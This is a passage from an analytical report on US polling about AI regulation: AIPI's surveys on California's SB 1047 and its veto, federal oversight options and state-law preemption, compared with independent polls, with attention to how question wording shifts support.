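- 51% thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety plans, and 25% thought they should.

Colson said this was an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that tech companies had not influenced. The claim is too strong, because these are technical choices on which most people would have had no opinion before the survey. Ball described Anthropic's reasoning in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded after the veto. He said the company worried about heavy liability for small breaches of procedure that hurt nobody, and about whistleblower rules so broad that they covered janitors. AIPI's release summarises the first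 question as a choice between preventing a catastrophe and paying for it afterwards, which leaves out most of that argument.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August anyway. He removed the Frontier Model Division and limited the attorney general to suing only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings judged that the second change, which Anthropic had requested, made the bill significantly less protective. AIPI's late-August question still opened with the July description of safety tests and liability, which fits both versions of the bill equally well. High support for that description therefore can't show whether voters preferred the stronger version.

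### The poll that a critic helped to write

AIPI said the September collaboration was a response to criticism of earlier polls on the bill. Ball was a good choice of partner because he had thought hard about the bill and disliked it for reasons that AIPI's earlier questions had barely touched. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for such new technology, or when a model would count as having "materially enabled" a harm. He worried more about open-source models, because he found it very hard to imagine how developers could release much more capable ones under the bill. He took the risks seriously, but wanted the state to start with transparency because the companies knew far more than the public about where the technology was heading.

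The question that he and Colson agreed on described the bill in more detail than AIPI's July wording, including audits, certified compliance, a new state board and civil actions by the attorney general. It dropped the accusation of fear-mongering and replaced the warnings about red tape and departing companies with Ball's kind of argument, that harming open-source AI could centralise power in the industry and hold back competition, innovation and even safety research. The case for the bill stayed much the same.

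Voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%. The 37-point lead was almost identical to the leads in July and early August, which is good evidence that AIPI had not created its majority by making opponents sound rude. However, the wording had changed in several ways at once, and the effects could have cancelled out. The agreed question left out the warning about lost jobs, which may persuade more people than a warning about concentrated power. It also put the supporters' argument last, whereas the July question had ended with the opponents' argument. This poll is still the best single measure of support for SB 1047, because a critic of the bill had accepted its wording.

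Later in the survey, Colson and Ball gave respondents fuller arguments, including that AI laws should deal with current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks. Asked which side they agreed with more, 54% chose supporters and 28% chose opponents. The change from "support" to "agree more with" probably caused little of the drop in support, since the same change in July had lowered support by only two points and had lowered opposition too.

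A third question named people and organisations on each side. Supporters included most of the legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union. Opponents included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors. The supporters' lead fell to 48–33, with 19% unsure. Much of the change came from Democrats, whose agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while Republicans' went from 46% to 47%. Seeing Pelosi on one side and Musk on the other may explain the Democrats' shift, but the question also added arguments about vague language and the burden on startups, which may also have contributed.

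Within one survey, the bill's lead shrank from 37 points to 15. Supporters still outnumbered opponents each time, and respondents were more concerned about bad actors using AI (54%) than about power concentrating in large technology companies (31%), the danger Ball had stressed. But many of the 62% changed their view after reading a few more sentences. Ball recalled that much of the debate over the bill had happened on Twitter and Substack and that conventional media arrived late, so most respondents had probably formed their opinion while reading the question. AIPI's July survey also suggests this. When asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, 60% chose "just right", although more than a third of the same people couldn't say whether the governor should sign it.

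### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons that the polls had hardly tested. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A voter could share all these views and still have told AIPI that advanced AI needs safety measures.

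Alan Rozenshtein, the podcast's host, was puzzled that Newsom worried about innovation while criticising the bill for covering too few models. Ball agreed that Newsom's message was confusing, but thought his point about model size had some merit. OpenAI's o1 models, released that month, gained much of their ability from spending more time on each answer, and Ball thought they would probably have fallen below the bill's thresholds.

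Whatever Newsom's reasons for the veto, AIPI's own July poll had already shown why it carried little political risk. Only 38% of voters said they would be more likely to re-elect a state representative who supported the bill, while 16% said less likely and 47% said it would make no difference. The result was consistent with AIPI's concession at its launch that AI mattered less to voters than other issues did.

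KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group whose findings helped lay the groundwork for SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Newsom signed in 2025.

### An independent survey a year later

The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) asked Californians about similar policies when the results could not help SB 1047 or its sponsors. The Carnegie Endowment's California programme designed the questions, the Omidyar Network funded the work, and YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in June and July 2025. In the survey, 77% agreed that government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57% who agreed strongly. Protecting whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI had 79%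 support and 8% opposition.

These figures are close to the 73% who backed mandatory testing in AIPI's July poll, so AIPI doesn't seem to have exaggerated how popular the main idea of SB 1047 was. But they don't measure support for the bill itself, because Klaus and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a principle, without mentioning a counterargument or a cost. AIPI had already found that a principle could be 15 points more popular than the bill containing it. A public computing platform, another part of SB 1047, had only 45% support in the Carnegie survey.

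The survey also suggests that Californians may want companies to test their systems for reasons that have little to do with the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. AIPI's questions, including the one Ball approved, justified the bill mainly by the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. When Carnegie let people list their greatest concerns about AI, 72% included privacy, 61% cybersecurity and 56% the loss of human control, but only 38% included help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

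## Polls on federal rules and on overriding state AI laws

Pollsters asking about SB 1047 could summarise the bill's text, but at the federal level there was often no single bill to ask about. AIPI therefore wrote its own descriptions of what the federal government might do and tied its polls to whatever officials were discussing.

The AI Policy Institute reported that 48% of voters in its December 2023 poll wanted the European Union to pass its AI Act and 13% did not, which leaves 39% without a view. It also reported that 64% wanted similar testing rules for powerful models in the United States.

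In June 2024, after senators had published a roadmap for AI policy, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,481 voters about four broad approaches. Its release, *New Poll*, reports 80% support for mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models, and 24% support for self-regulation by companies. These figures add up to 104%, so voters must have been able to favour more than one approach, although according to the release the question forced them to choose. The 80% therefore can't be the share who put mandates first.

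Support for the federal AI safety institute is hard to track across AIPI's polls. In January 2025, 56% of respondents supported giving the institute a permanent basis in law and 12% opposed it. In January 2026, AIPI asked voters in ten House districts about the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and found 49% in favour and 23% against. Five months later, it found 64% in favour and 17% against in a national sample. By then AIPI had added to the question that the office had testing agreements with major companies and that a future administration could eliminate it. Either the new wording or the new sample could explain much of the 15-point rise.

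The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported 81% support for regulatory guardrails in both of its early-2026 polls of contested seats. Only 8% of respondents in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), based on surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 districts, also found large majorities of both parties in favour of regulation, including a new federal agency for AI. AIPI's choice of seats is therefore unlikely to explain its result.

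### Three approaches, compared in pairs

AIPI's June 2026 survey is its fullest attempt to find out what people want from federal policy. Its main questions compare three approaches, two at a time:

- With no regulation, developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- With mandatory standards, which AIPI called "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
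- With a ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved that they would be safe.

Comparing the options in pairs keeps supporters of two similar options from splitting their vote and shows whether one option beats both of the others. Mandatory standards beat both alternatives each time AIPI asked.

| Pairing | January 2025 | January 2026, House districts | June 2026 |
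|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 73–7 (20% unsure) | 81–8 (11%) | 78–8 (14%) |
| Standards or a ban | 58–20 (22%) | 64–22 (14%) | 66–21 (13%) |
| A ban or no regulation | 48–18 (34%) | 62–20 (18%) | 63–17 (19%) |

Support for standards seems to have grown since January 2025, but most of the change comes from fewer people being unsure. Among those who picked a side, 91% chose standards over no regulation in all three surveys. The share choosing standards over a ban was also steady, at 74% in the first two surveys and 76% in the third. Only the choice between a ban and no regulation shifted much, with the ban rising from 73% to 79% of those who chose between them. The 2026 surveys sampled likely voters, who may be more willing to give an opinion than the general respondents of 2025.

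AIPI also changed the standards its polls described. In the January 2025 version, a government oversight board had to certify a model before a company could release it. The 2026 versions dropped the board. Certification is a much stronger rule than a general duty to add guardrails, yet it got just as much support among people with an opinion. It seems more likely that few voters weigh one clause in a paragraph about preventing bioweapons than that they don't mind a licensing board.

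The published wording of these questions doesn't match the AI Policy Institute's statement that it presented regulation in them "with the counterargument attached". None of the options mentions slower innovation, higher costs or competition with China, while the standards option names the disasters the rules are supposed to prevent. Other questions in the survey did include objections, and support in those was somewhat lower.

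Question order may also have increased support for AIPI's position. If the toplines follow the order that respondents saw, people reached these pairings after reading repeatedly about cyberattacks and bioweapons. AIPI had also asked whether they agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addressed it, and 84% agreed. That question combined a disputed claim with a proposal, so respondents who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no good answer. The cover of AIPI's report says that 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch", but they were also agreeing with a statement that included no drawbacks or objections.

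### How the alternatives change the answer

The ban is the clearest case of the alternative changing the result. It had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. AIPI concluded that most of the 63% were rejecting an unregulated industry, not calling for prohibition. That seems right, since the ban lost two-thirds of its support when voters could reject an unregulated industry by choosing mandatory standards.

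AIPI made a similar argument about data centers, but the evidence there is weaker. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new data centers out of their community and 21% would allow them. With guardrails, opposition fell to 38% and the share who would allow them rose to 47%. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) concludes that opposition depends less on the data centers than on whether they come with rules. But two-thirds of the opposition remained, even though the rules included retraining for workers. The release also describes the 47% as "majority support", although it is less than half.

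It makes a more serious mistake in saying that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a third pairing, in which both options allowed data centers and respondents chose only whether to regulate the AI. When respondents could reject the data center, Democrats split 44% to 44% and Republicans accepted the regulated data center by 54% to 29%.

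The guardrails in these questions, such as rules against bioweapons, also had little to do with why people dislike data centers. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA TODAY article reprinted in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, lists energy and water use, electronic waste and noise as common concerns.

A critic could object that beating "no regulation" proves little because hardly anyone defends it. Business groups that oppose state AI laws, for example, usually argue for one national rule. AIPI's best reply is another question from the same survey, in which 65% preferred a required government review of advanced models before release and 22% preferred a voluntary one. Voluntary review was a real policy, as President Trump had signed an order on 2 June, eight days before the survey began, asking developers to submit their models for it. The survey described both options briefly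 and fairly neutrally. With this realistic alternative in place of "no regulation", support for the stricter option fell by 13 points and support for its rival nearly tripled, but the stricter option still led by 43 points.

Support was lower among voters under 35, 50% of whom preferred required review. AIPI didn't say whether officials could stop a release if a model failed, which is the main difference between an inspection and a licence. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of adults would let the federal government block a risky system, so many of AIPI's respondents might have accepted that power too.

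Support ranged from 59% to 78% across AIPI's eight questions on federal oversight, partly because the questions covered different policies. Support was 59% for tests by government experts and 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their own models. Both questions included arguments for and against. The 12-point gap could mean that people would rather have companies do the testing, or that they responded to the second question's wording about preventing "large-scale harm". AIPI says it used split samples for some items, but the toplines list smaller sample sizes only for follow-up questions about votes and party. If the same people answered all eight questions, they may have tried to be consistent, and wording could have a larger effect than the range suggests.

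ITIF criticized another pollster, Blue Rose Research, for leading with an alarming figure about superintelligence and burying a near-even split between optimists and pessimists. AIPI similarly gives the most prominence to the off switch, which almost nobody would oppose. The 65–22 result on required review is less striking but more relevant to a decision the government actually faces.

### The attempts to block state laws

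Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether states should regulate AI. In May the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. A five-year compromise in the Senate failed to win enough support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Opponents of the provision included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general.

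Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, but that attempt also stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceding on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Nine days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order would spare some areas, such as laws on children, according to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (2025). Agencies were slow to carry it out, and by June 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of "onerous" state laws, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained.

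The case for a single national rule is stronger than the Senate vote might suggest. Thierer argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that conflicting state mandates would discourage competition and investment nationwide, and that Congress should protect interstate commerce without waiting for the courts. Critics of state laws also point out that California's market is so large that its rules can bind companies everywhere, although voters in other states have no say in them. Defenders of state laws reply that local officials often see harms first and that Congress may never act. This reply applied especially to the 2025 moratorium because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

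AIPI's January 2025 survey contained no question about state laws. Other groups polled on the moratorium, and several had taken a side. One was Common Sense Media, which led a coalition against it. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey by Echelon Insights in which 59% of voters opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. When the question said that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81% agreed.

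The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported a YouGov poll with a plainer question. Asked about legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", 55% of respondents were opposed and 18% were in favour. In November the institute asked about adding such a provision to a military spending bill, and 57% were opposed and 19% in favour. Some of those opposed may have been objecting to the use of a defence bill for an unrelated purpose.

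Two surveys from the same week in November produced nearly opposite results. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry group, found that 71% preferred a single national policy to "50 individual states mandating their own". The share rose to 75% after a series of questions that mostly stressed the dangers of fragmented rules. There was no "don't know" option. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) found that 52% thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not. Demand Progress (2025) was leading a campaign against preemption at the time.

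| Poll | Choice | States keep power | National rule or ban on state laws | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Block states for ten years | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Block states through a military bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 29% | 71% | no such option |
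| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Allow state laws or not | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal minimum or single standard | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| AIPI House districts, January 2026 | Allow state rules or not | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| AIPI House districts, January 2026 | State rules alongside federal ones, or federal override | 49% | 37% | 14% |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can want national rules and still want their state to go further. TechNet asked who should set policy but didn't mention that states would lose the power to add to it. When Demand Progress made this explicit, 53% wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed and 34% wanted a single standard with no additions. That question came late in the survey, after earlier questions had presented preemption as a Republican plan, so the margin may be inflated. But even in TechNet's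 poll, 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

### AIPI's questions on preemption

AIPI's House survey in January 2026 asked two questions about preemption. AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) shows a 19-point lead for letting states set their own AI rules over barring them from doing so. The lead shrank to 12 points when AIPI asked whether states should keep that power even if the federal government also regulated AI. On this second question, Republicans preferred that federal law override state laws, by 45% to 42%. AIPI's release about its polls in contested seats left out the results of both questions.

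In June AIPI added a middle option, that states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", and 50% chose it. Another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were unsure. Congress was again considering preemption, this time in a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposed the bill, said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

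AIPI called preemption the "weakest-performing proposal" in its survey and added the 50% to the 20% to conclude that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. That is true while there is no federal law. But the middle option, which the 50% chose, is compatible with preemption later, and "until" suggests that state authority would end once Congress acted. Adding the 50% to the 16% gives 66% who chose an answer under which states would lose their power now or might lose it after a federal law passed. An advocate of the Obernolte–Trahan bill could quote that figure with about as much justification as AIPI quotes its own.

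The 16% is therefore good evidence against another moratorium without federal rules, but it is little evidence of opinion on a trade in which Congress sets a standard and states give up theirs. The January result of 49–37 is more useful for that question, although it covers only ten districts. Senator Marsha Blackburn's position in 2025 was close to the middle option. She turned against the moratorium and said that federal protections had to be in place before Congress could justifiably block the states.

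### Comparisons with independent polls

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a good check on AIPI's polling because it surveys a panel recruited by random sampling. In February and March 2026, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. In June and July, 68% said it had done too little, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the earlier survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. This fits the view that most people prefer national rules but don't necessarily want to block state ones.

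Annenberg's results lend less support to AIPI's claim that partisan differences are "negligible". In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. AIPI found a gap of five points on mandatory standards. The difference probably comes from the questions, since Annenberg's was about the record of a government that Republicans were running. Still, AIPI found its narrow gaps by asking about policies with no party attached, and they could widen for a real bill with sponsors from a particular party.

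Other polls show that people want the government to act. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But questions like this don't mention any drawback to acting, and the drawback opponents mention most is losing ground to China.

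The pollster Inquire put a version of that trade-off to voters in Iowa and Ohio in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 67% in each state wanted reasonable safety measures even if the US was "not always first in the global AI race", while about a quarter preferred innovation with fewer rules. Republicans were much closer to an even split, at 50–39 in Iowa and 56–38 in Ohio. Being "not always first" is a mild drawback, and few people oppose "reasonable" measures. In AIPI's June survey, the argument against shared international standards was that China would continue without restrictions, and 55% supported the standards while 26% opposed them. Voters still favoured rules in both polls, but by smaller margins than when the alternative was simply no regulation.

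### Who used the June survey

The June survey reached general readers as well as specialists. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram carried the USA TODAY article, which led with the 68% who preferred a formal review process and mentioned that Trump's order had made review voluntary. The article left out the alternative respondents were offered, which was light-touch oversight. In *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, Cawley (2026) saw the results as a warning to businesses about customers' distrust of AI. Neither article quoted a lawmaker using the survey.

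Campaigners have used AIPI's work more directly. In an April 2026 memo on AI polling, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cited AIPI's January 2024 finding that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. In June 2026, 74% of AIPI's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. That is a prediction about politics in general, so it doesn't show that AI would decide their own votes.
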